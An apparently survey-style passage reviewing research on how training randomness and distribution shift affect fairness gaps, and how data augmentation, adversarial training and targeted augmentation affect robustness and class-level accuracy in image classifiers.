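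Small groups are the main reason for this sensitivity. High-income women were the smallest group in the census data, and their predictions changed during later training at almost twice the rate of any other group's. A few changed predictions can shift a small group's error rate considerably but barely affect overall accuracy. The variation persisted under established fairness methods, including an equalised-odds penalty.

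The most recent batches affect the gap most, so a developer can change it at the end of training. Training finished networks for one more epoch, with the data ordered so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high- and low-income women, reduced the gap about as much as the established methods did. When the last batches contained three low-income women for each high-income woman, the gap grew, even in networks that were still training with an equalised-odds penalty. Overall accuracy changed little. The dataset and the penalty were the same in both cases, so an auditor who checked only those would not detect the manipulation.

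Randomness in training can also affect much larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with two billion parameters, using six random seeds and no fairness penalty. All six versions started from identical parameters. Their error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on new recordings of the kind used in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The version with the lowest error rate on the familiar kind of recording had the highest on Common Voice.

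For the ethnic group with the highest error rate, the results varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The usual confidence interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide, because it reflects which recordings are in the test set, not how the model would change if retrained. A larger and more balanced test set for accents made the confidence interval nine times narrower but hardly changed the variation between seeds. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460 hours sharply reduced the seed's influence on most measures but did not eliminate it.

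Other training settings affect which fairness method looks best. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods that act during training, using seven tabular datasets. An earlier benchmark had ranked HSIC first, but it used only one group of settings for each dataset. The new study varied the batch size, the network size and the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step). On the Adult dataset, prejudice remover and a simple penalty on the gap in average predictions then did as well as HSIC, and sometimes better.

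HSIC did less well on the small COMPAS and German Credit datasets, which may be because it compares pairs of examples within each batch and small batches contain fewer pairs. With very large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well on Adult failed to train properly, but adversarial debiasing still gave good fairness scores.

When the researchers compared each method at its best settings, several were competitive on almost every dataset. This comparison probably overstates how well the less stable methods perform, because it keeps only the best of many runs, and a method whose results vary widely is more likely to have an unusually good one.

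Retraining can also change who receives a favourable decision. On the Adult dataset, predictions for 17% of people differed between equally accurate models trained without a penalty. The share was 30% with the penalty on average predictions and 47% with adversarial debiasing. Part of the increase may come from different penalty weights rather than different seeds, since the study used three weights for each method.

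### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on how much the gap varies between them. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gap across runs and d the true difference between two methods. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

16 · (σ/d)²

runs. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of two percentage points. If a penalty truly reduces it by two points, a developer needs about 16 runs with the penalty and 16 without. If the reduction is only one point, the developer needs about 64 of each. When there is just one run of each method, the two gaps must differ by more than 5.5 points before the difference exceeds what the seed alone would usually produce.

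Ginjala and colleagues used this type of calculation for the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio would take three seeds per system for gender, five for ethnicity and 94 for accent. These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the researchers estimated the variation from six runs. The required number also changed by more than a factor of two when they used more training data, so researchers have to estimate the variation for each task rather than rely on a standard number of runs.

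In the comparison of 17 mitigation methods described earlier, Chen and colleagues ran each method 50 times, enough to detect differences of a little over half a standard deviation. Few studies of large networks have that many runs, which can affect their conclusions. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues cite a study of clinical texts in which fairness methods brought no statistically significant improvement once the analysis allowed for randomness in training.

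They propose training one network for many epochs and measuring the gap after each, which takes less computation than training many networks. On the census data, the distribution of gaps over 200 epochs of one run closely matched the distribution over 200 separate runs. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions was 0.07, although a test on samples of this size would not reliably detect a difference below about 0.14. The method works only if training continues for many epochs after accuracy has settled. Developers often adapt large models for a single epoch, as Ginjala and colleagues did in their main experiments, which leaves no later epochs to measure.

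More training runs can't make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same cases. A credible comparison needs enough runs to estimate the variation from training, and enough people from the smallest group in the test set to estimate that group's error rate.

### From one place to another

A model's gap can also change when the same model is used on different people or with different equipment. Suppose a hospital trains a model that detects 90% of severe cases of a disease and 60% of mild ones. Two-thirds of the sick patients in both groups have severe cases, so the model detects 80% of sick patients in each group and meets equal opportunity. The table shows two ways the same model could fail to meet equal opportunity at another hospital.

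| | Severe cases detected | Mild cases detected | Share of cases that are severe | All cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, both groups | 90% | 60% | 2/3 | 80% |
| Second hospital, group A | 90% | 60% | 2/3 | 80% |
| Second hospital, group B has milder cases | 90% | 60% | 1/3 | 70% |
| Second hospital, group B has a different scanner | 75% | 60% | 2/3 | 70% |

Both changes produce a gap of ten percentage points, but the remedies differ. If group B has milder cases, the developer can predict the gap from the first hospital's data by giving mild cases more weight, and can then retrain the model with those weights. If group B's images come from a different scanner, reweighting the first hospital's images won't reveal the gap, and the developer needs images from the new scanner.

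Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, argue that the right remedy depends on the structure of the change in the data, and propose statistical tests to identify which parts have changed. In two medical applications, they found that several parts of the data changed together, a more complex pattern than researchers often assume. A penalty designed for only one kind of change may therefore fail.

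In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built new census datasets covering every US state and several years, partly because the Adult dataset comes from a 1994 survey and has peculiarities that limit how far its results apply elsewhere. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, both accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen, in ways that were hard to predict. Equalising true-positive rates in the training state did not ensure equal rates in other states. *Context matters for fairness* (2022) used the same census data and also found that the effects of fairness methods differed between states.

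The evidence from medical imaging is similar. *The limits of fair medical imaging artificial intelligence in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied disease classifiers for chest X-rays from several hospitals and countries. Methods that stopped the classifiers from using demographic shortcuts reduced fairness gaps between demographic groups on data from the original source, but these classifiers were often not the fairest at new sites. The fairest classifiers there tended to have internal features with less information about patients' demographic groups.

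If that pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for some common penalties. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues found that penalising the gap in average predictions between groups usually made gender and other attributes easier to recover from a network's internal features. Such a penalty could reduce the gap at the training site but make that improvement less likely to carry over to new sites. Neither study tested this directly, and the link between demographic information and fairness at new sites is a correlation.

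The last-layer method does not establish whether a fairness penalty's effect survives beyond the training data. Mao and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer to CelebA with balanced data and a penalty, and obtained an equalised-odds gap of 0.062 on CelebA's test images. They present this as evidence that fairness can survive a change in the data, but only the network's features came from another dataset. The new last layer, which made the decisions, was trained and tested on CelebA. The experiment is therefore like a hospital adapting a purchased model to its own patients rather than using it unchanged.

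Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to produce more tissue images, chest X-rays and skin photographs of under-represented groups and conditions. They then trained classifiers on the real and generated images together. This made the classifiers more accurate for under-represented groups, and fairness improved especially on data from new sources. Generated images can give a model more varied examples of a small group, which a fairness penalty cannot do because it only changes how the model uses the examples it has. The result therefore shows that an improvement in fairness can carry over to new places, but it is evidence for augmentation, not for penalties.

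## Whether augmentation protects against changes it did not imitate

Ktena and colleagues found that generated images improved their medical classifiers' performance on data from new sources. It is hard to predict whether other kinds of augmentation will also help, because developers choose the alterations before knowing what data the model will be used on. Researchers have tested models trained with augmentation on deliberate attacks, corruptions such as noise and fog, and photographs from new places.

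### Adding augmentation to adversarial training

Tests of adversarial robustness commonly use CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. By 2020, three research teams had tried adding methods such as Mixup to adversarial training, the standard defence, but none had achieved more robustness than ordinary crops gave.

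Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a way to make the combination work. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting: partway through, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it still rises on training images. Some augmentation methods prevent this fall, but the best accuracy they reach during training is no higher than with crops. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore added weight averaging, which keeps a running average θ′ of the network's parameters θ and uses the average for testing:

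θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ set to 0.999, the average mainly reflects the last thousand or so training steps. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with 36 million parameters.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

Without averaging, CutMix was no better than crops. Averaging added about five points with CutMix but less than one with crops. In a larger network, CutMix with averaging reached 60.07%, compared with 57.20% for the previous best result without extra data.

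The researchers trained only two networks for each setting and kept the better one, so any single comparison may partly reflect luck. However, CutMix beat crops in all six network designs, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. It also raised clean accuracy in the four larger networks but lowered it from 83.1% to 80.6% in ResNet-18, the smallest.

Rebuffi and colleagues' explanation relies on the variety among equally good models. They compared three snapshots of one network from different points in a CutMix run. The snapshots had about the same robust accuracy, but on 10,000 test images, each made on average 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging the parameters of such snapshots works much like averaging their predictions, so errors made by only one snapshot tend to disappear. With crops alone, robust overfitting makes later snapshots worse than earlier ones, and a long average includes too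 many bad ones. The best average for crops covered only about 130 steps (τ = 0.9925), whereas with CutMix a longer average was always better.

Mixup improved on crops by only 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending two images destroys the fine detail that a robust network needs, while pasting a patch preserves the detail within each region.

Weight averaging may not be essential. *Data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training* reports significant gains without it, using a new type of crop that produces more varied images. According to its results, more diverse alterations can raise both clean and robust accuracy. Harder alterations can raise robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy, but beyond some point they lower both.

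### Augmentation without adversarial training

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) seem at first to contradict these findings in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*. They tested five newer methods: Mixup, CutMix, a version of Mixup that blends a network's internal features, Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image) and images from a diffusion model. They increased the share of training images each method altered from 10% to 100% in ten steps, and also combined each method with a "classic" mixture of crops, flips, rotations and colour changes.

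Used alone, both versions of Mixup and CutMix made networks much easier to attack than training without augmentation did, and the damage grew with the share of altered images. Cutout alone slightly reduced robustness, and the generated images alone slightly improved it. When any of these methods was combined with classic augmentation, the networks were more robust than those trained without augmentation. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only alongside the classic ones.

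In their results, classic augmentation alone (crops, flips, rotations and colour changes) brought a large improvement. Adding Cutout kept the improvement large, while adding any of the other four newer methods made it smaller. Classic augmentation could therefore account for the whole gain, with the newer methods contributing nothing.

The two studies trained and tested their networks very differently, so their results are compatible.

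| | Rebuffi and colleagues | Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adversarial | Ordinary |
| Weight averaging | Yes | None reported |
| Main attack budget | 8/255 | 1/255 |
| Baseline | Crops | No augmentation |
| Share of images altered | Fixed for each method | 10% to 100% |

When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues raised the attack budget to 8/255, the attacks fooled all their networks on more than 99.7% of CIFAR-10 images, whatever the augmentation. The networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained adversarially, with CutMix and weight averaging, withstood more than half of such attacks. Augmentation can strengthen adversarial training, but it is a poor substitute for it. Neither study varied the share of altered images during adversarial training, so it remains unclear whether that share matters as much there.

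Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues attribute the harm to "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people and that an attacker can easily alter. They found each augmented image's nearest neighbour among three sets: images built from non-robust features, images built from robust ones, and other augmented images. The neighbour was in the non-robust set for 54% of CutMix images but only 13% of classic ones. Most of this difference arises because classic images resemble one another. The nearest neighbour was another classic image for 78% of them, while only 16% of CutMix images had another CutMix image as their nearest neighbour. Among images whose neighbour came from either feature set, the non-robust share was 64% for CutMix and 60% for classic augmentation, so the comparison gives little support to the explanation.

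In more recent tests, augmentation alone also offered little protection. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten existing augmentation methods on a larger network trained in the ordinary way. The best method reached 13.7% accuracy against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.4% without augmentation.

They attribute much of the benefit of mixing methods to soft labels, which spread the answer over several classes, rather than to the mixed images. When they gave soft labels to networks trained with RandAugment, which normally leaves labels unchanged, accuracy under attack rose from 6% to 43%. But this test used a single-step attack, which often misses the worst change. One mixing method scored 31.7% against the single-step attack and 12.8% against PGD, so the benefit of soft labels could also shrink considerably under a stronger attack.

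The method that Wang, Li and colleagues propose reached 48.8% against PGD. It trains a separate network in advance to produce small changes that mislead classifiers, then adds these changes to the training images. This takes less computation than finding the worst change again at every step, but the method works by imitating the attack.

### The best current defences

The largest recent gains in adversarial robustness have come from generated images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the CutMix study, reports that images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images raised robust accuracy to 63.58%. Adding CutMix raised this to 64.20%, so CutMix contributed much less once the network had a large supply of new images.

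RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 entry at a perturbation budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. This network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained adversarially with 300 million synthetic images. A related network trained on synthetic images alone still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

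A modified version of the top network scored higher against AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but another attack cut its accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the 75.28% figure and names this version the most robust, which overstates the best known result by about 1.5 percentage points.

More data and larger networks may not close the remaining gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a projection that performance on CIFAR-10 will plateau near 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that people misclassify it too.

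These defences still lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of undefended networks of the same or a similar design. At the standard budgets, the average shortfall was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because Bunzel found an undefended network of the same design for every ImageNet model. About three-quarters of the CIFAR-100 comparisons used a similar design, and the shortfall was 14.0 points where the design matched exactly.

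### From one corruption to another

Protection against corruptions such as fog or sensor faults might be easier to achieve than protection against an attacker, because these corruptions are not chosen to be the worst possible change, but early results were discouraging. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted images. The networks did better than people on the type of distortion they had trained on but very badly on other types. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not protect a network against uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two types of noise look much alike to people.

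Augmentation does sometimes protect against changes it did not imitate. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports that training with Gaussian noise of a carefully chosen strength also helped with many corruptions absent from training. But protection against one kind of change can increase vulnerability to another. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest of five levels of artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.5 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. Croce and colleagues also report that adversarial training does help when results are averaged over all types of corruption.

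*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) explains the pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur. Most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, so random noise obscures the fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to rely on the coarse patterns, much as noise on one feature shifted the weight to the other in the two-feature example. Fog and low contrast mainly disturb these coarse patterns that the network has learned to rely on.

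Experiments by Yin and colleagues fit this account. Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training both made models more robust to high-frequency corruptions but less robust to low-frequency ones. Yin and colleagues suggest using more varied augmentations. AutoAugment, which searches for a combination of operations that gives high accuracy on clean images, achieved the best results at the time on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

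Variety could help by teaching a network something general about corruptions, or just by making it more likely that some training images resemble the test images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found evidence for the second explanation. They described each alteration t by φ(t), the average change it makes to a network's internal features, and measured the distance from an augmentation method A to a corruption c as

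d(A, c) = min ‖φ(a) − φ(c)‖, over many alterations a drawn from A

The formula uses the smallest distance because a network may learn from a few relevant examples among many irrelevant ones. Suppose φ is a single number and the corruption is at 10. A method that always produces alterations at 6 has d = 4. A method that spreads its alterations evenly from −10 to 10 has an average distance of 10, but its closest alterations almost match the corruption, so d is near zero.

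Mintun and colleagues found that a small distance correlated strongly with a low error on the corruption. They then built a benchmark from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C by this measure but about as difficult for an ordinary network. Recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on it than on ImageNet-C. Researchers who develop methods on ImageNet-C may therefore be favouring alterations that happen to resemble its corruptions. AugMix's exclusion of overlapping operations does not rule this out, because two operations with different names can change a network's features in similar ways.

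The 2025 tests by Wang, Li and colleagues also found uneven protection. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with three families of ordinary changes.

| Training | Pixel changes | Distortions | Geometric changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 16.3% | 44.0% | 77.5% |
| RandAugment | 53.3% | 54.4% | 86.7% |
| AugMix | 38.8% | 67.1% | 81.9% |
| Mixup | 23.4% | 51.7% | 79.0% |
| DiffuseMix | 12.8% | 58.2% | 69.2% |

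RandAugment, whose operations include rotating and shearing images, did best on geometric changes, and AugMix did best on distortions. DiffuseMix uses a diffusion model to produce new versions of training images. It raised accuracy on distortions by 14 points but lowered it on the other two families of changes, which a developer who tested only distortions would have missed.

### The dispute over shape bias

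Style transfer seemed to offer more general protection. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on stylised images raised the network's figure to 81%.

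Training on stylised and ordinary images together also made ResNet-50 more robust to corruptions, although the training images contained none of them. Its error score on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the model's greater reliance on shape, which is plausible because noise and blur damage textures more than outlines.

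One of their results fits this explanation less well. The network trained only on stylised images relied most on shape, but its corruption score of 77.3 was no better than the ordinary network's. This is not decisive, because the network trained on stylised images was also much less accurate on clean photographs.

Mummadi and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained networks on different combinations of natural images, stylised images and images that emphasised object edges. Training on edges can increase a network's reliance on shape without varying the style. If shape were the cause, networks that relied more on it should have been more robust, regardless of how they had learned to. They found no clear correlation between reliance on shape and robustness, but stylised images were essential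 for high robustness. They concluded that the variation in style produced the robustness and that the preference for shape was a by-product.

The augmentation worked either way, but the explanation affects what a developer should do next. If the protection came from relying on shape, the developer could pick the most shape-reliant of several equally accurate models, or train on drawings of outlines. If Mummadi and colleagues are right, neither would reliably help, and the developer should vary the style of the training images instead.

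### New photographs

Corruption benchmarks use software to alter existing photographs, but most changes in a deployed model's inputs come from new places, cameras or subjects. Medical research seldom tests for these changes. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 516 studies of diagnostic image analysis, fewer than 6% of which tested their models on outside data.

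Martínez-Martínez and colleagues combine AugMix with adversarial training and report better performance under distribution shift on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound images. However, they created the shifts by changing the images' contrast, and they used the same contrast changes in training. Their experiment therefore does not test whether the method protects against changes it did not imitate, such as a new hospital's equipment.

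Taori and colleagues (2020) carried out the broadest test on natural changes in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including new photographs, video frames and artificial corruptions. More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so the researchers separated this general improvement from any extra protection. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the original test set, and defined effective robustness as

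ρ(f) = accuracy of f on new images − β(accuracy of f on original images)

Suppose standard models with 76% accuracy on the original images typically reach 64% on the new ones, and those with 80% typically reach 69%. If augmentation raises a model from 76% to 80% on the original images and from 64% to 69% on the new ones, its effective robustness is zero. The model has improved on the new images, but only to the level typical of standard models with 80% accuracy on the original ones.

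By this measure, Taori and colleagues found little or no transfer from artificial to natural changes. Models that were unusually resistant to noise, blur or adversarial attacks generally had no extra protection on new photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped in several cases but closed only a small part of the gap.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) partly contradicts this. It introduced DeepAugment and found that artificial augmentation improved accuracy on a new collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Augmentation helped with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with some others, such as the country where a photograph was taken. No method consistently helped with every change. Mintun and colleagues' results help reconcile the two studies. Distorting the textures of training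 images makes some of them resemble paintings but does not reproduce the differences between French and Japanese shopfronts.

Varied training data may offer broader protection. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learns to match images from the web with their captions, was far more robust to natural changes than earlier models. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text when classifying, and the loss function. To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, they recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained models with and without them. They concluded that the variety of the images was the main cause and the other four factors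 contributed little or nothing.

However, a varied training set may already contain the kinds of image that are supposed to be new to the model. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed renditions such as drawings and paintings from a large web dataset and trained CLIP models on the remaining natural photographs. These models lost much of CLIP's advantage on renditions. This suggests that web-scale training protects a model largely because the model has seen more types of image, not because it has learned to handle unseen ones.

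### Augmentation aimed at a known difference

A developer who knows how new places will differ can imitate that difference. Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied wildlife cameras, whose backgrounds vary from one location to another. A particular rock or tree in the background is useless for recognising animals elsewhere, but the habitat it shows is useful, because a species that lives in forests is unlikely to appear in a desert. Gao and colleagues recommend randomising the misleading features of a location and preserving the useful ones.

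A variant of the earlier two-feature example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the target equals a habitat feature h, and a background feature s happens to equal h at the few locations in the training data. At new locations, h and s are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear model with the smallest weights that minimise its training error gives the following results.

| Augmentation | Weight on h | Weight on s | Squared error at new locations |
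|---|---|---|---|
| None, or flips that change neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Randomise s only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Randomise both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Randomising the whole background is worse here than doing nothing, because it also removes the useful information about habitat. With more training locations, h and s would differ at some of them, and even a model trained in the ordinary way could learn to ignore s.

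Gao and colleagues prove similar results for a more general linear model. Targeted augmentation lets a model perform well in new places after training on fewer. Generic augmentation leaves the model reliant on misleading features, and randomising everything that varies between places discards useful features.

They then tested the idea on three real datasets. For the wildlife cameras, they cut animals out of photographs and pasted them onto empty backgrounds from locations where the same species had appeared, which changed the rocks and trees but roughly preserved the habitat. For tissue slides from several hospitals, they randomised the colour of the stain, which depends on each laboratory's procedures and not on whether the tissue contains a tumour. The third dataset was recordings of birdsong. By each dataset's usual measure, accuracy in new places was 3.2 to 15.2 percentage points higher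 than the best previous results.

These gains are larger and more practical than those generic augmentation usually brings on natural changes, but they depend on knowledge that the training data may not contain. Someone had to know that stain colour varies between laboratories and that habitat matters to animals. The wildlife method also needs the outline of each animal and images of empty backgrounds. If a new hospital's scanner also blurred its slides, there would be no reason to expect randomised stain colours to protect against the blur.

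## Which classes, groups and individuals gain or lose

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls for some types of image, and a gap between two groups can close without either group gaining. A developer has to check classes, groups and individuals separately to find out who gains and who loses.

### Classes that random cropping harms

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a large fall in accuracy on a few of them barely affects the average. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks with random crops of increasing strength and averaged the results of 20 networks at each level. At the weakest level the networks saw whole images, while at the strongest a crop could keep as little as 8% of an image. Average accuracy rose with stronger crops, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and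 from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

For each class, they tested the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy. They could reject it with 95% confidence for 45 classes and with 99% confidence for 26. If cropping had made no difference to any class, chance would produce about 50 rejections at 95% and 10 at 99%, so only the stricter test gives clear evidence of harm. The harm also depended on the type of network. At 99% confidence, they could reject the hypothesis for seven classes with a vision transformer and for none with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network.

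The harm can carry over to other tasks, because developers often reuse networks trained on ImageNet. Balestriero and colleagues kept their networks fixed and trained a new last layer on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one class was 70% when the original training didn't use random crops and 30% when it did. This example is probably extreme, because there were so many classes to choose from, but a developer who picked the network with the best average accuracy on ImageNet would have had no warning of the drop.

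Balestriero and colleagues suggest that the same crop can preserve the label for one class but not for another. Trained networks could recognise some classes from 8% of the image, but for others accuracy began to fall when a crop kept about half. When the researchers stopped cropping images from the harmed classes, accuracy on those classes still fell as the crops on all the other classes became stronger.

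### Ambiguous labels and confusable classes

Some of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels, which give each image only one class, although many images contain several objects or fit several classes. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, are separate classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored networks with improved labels that allow more than one correct answer. They compared each class's accuracy under the strongest crops with its best accuracy at any crop strength. The number of classes that lost more than four percentage points fell from 83 with the original labels to 37 with the improved ones, and no class lost more than 11 points with the improved labels. For barn spiders, the strongest crops gave the best accuracy.

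Among the 50 classes with the largest losses on the original labels, the average loss shrank from five points to one. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of the labels, because the researchers picked these classes for their large losses, some of which may have been due to chance. The fall from 83 classes to 37 doesn't have this problem.

Much of the remaining harm arises because cropping can make two classes look alike. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, but training still rewards the answer "car", so the network starts to label photographs of wheels "car" as well. The first remedy failed because leaving the wheel photographs uncropped does not remove the misleading crops, which come from the car photographs. To improve accuracy on wheels, the developer has to crop cars less.

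Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the most affected classes into four types, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. About 53% were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks. Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards, and 16% were between nearly identical classes. The remaining 10% were between objects unrelated in meaning, such as bath towels and pillows.

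The researchers then looked for classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as crops became stronger. For the 50 classes with the largest increase, they chose the crop strength that gave the fewest total mistakes, counting images wrongly assigned to the class as well as images of the class that the network missed.

| Training | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 most harmed classes | Accuracy, other 950 classes |
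|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild crops for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No crops for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Weaker crops for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Weaker crops for the over-predicted classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes by 2.4 points and lowered the overall average by 0.1 points. That is a little under half the gain that mild crops for every class would achieve. The gain may be smaller on new images, because the researchers appear to have counted the mistakes on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy.

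Other augmentation methods also affect classes unevenly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that random colour changes often made models confuse classes that differ mainly in colour or texture, and that Mixup could increase confusion between related classes on CIFAR-100. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines this problem for methods that mix images and proposes a way to search for the augmentation that favours particular classes least.

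### Uneven gains from adversarial training

Adversarial training can produce even larger differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255. With ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero for every class.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
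|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The classes that were hardest to recognise lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so a shortage of images of the harder classes, such as cats, can't be the reason. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found differences between classes across many datasets and network designs, and adversarial training seemed to increase them. The paper attributes these differences at least partly to classes having similar features, which makes them easy to confuse.

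Xu and colleagues analyse an artificial problem in which one class is more spread out than the other. In a one-feature version, the compact class follows a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class follows one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The classes are equally common, and the classifier separates them with one boundary. Ordinary training puts the boundary at −0.34, where average error on clean data is lowest.

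If an adversary can move any point by up to 1, the worst attack shifts each class towards the other. Adversarial training therefore produces the best boundary for classes with means of −1 and 1. This boundary is at 0.24, closer to the centre of the spread-out class.

| Boundary and data | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean data | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
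| Ordinary, under attack | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial, clean data | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, under attack | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack, which is what it minimises. But all the benefit goes to the compact class, and the spread-out class does worse both on clean data and under attack. The cats in CIFAR-10 did gain some robustness, because the ordinary network started with none.

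Small changes to the inputs can harm some classes more than others even when a classifier is equally accurate on all of them on clean data. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an artificial example in which a classifier is about equally accurate on three classes, but one class is much closer to a decision boundary, so small changes would cause more errors in it.

Developers can focus training on the weak classes. Xu and colleagues gave errors in those classes more weight and trained on larger attacks against their images. Together, these changes raised robust accuracy in the worst class from 17.3% to 30.5% and average robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.3%, while average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. Reweighting errors alone was not enough. When the researchers gave more weight to the deer class's vulnerability to attack, its clean accuracy fell. A reweighting method adapted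 from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* raised the worst class's robust accuracy only to 19.9%.

A more recent method, from *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), substantially improved robustness for cats and deer, the weakest CIFAR-10 classes, with slight losses for some strong classes. Its robust accuracy also varied less between classes than that of any other method compared, including under AutoAttack.

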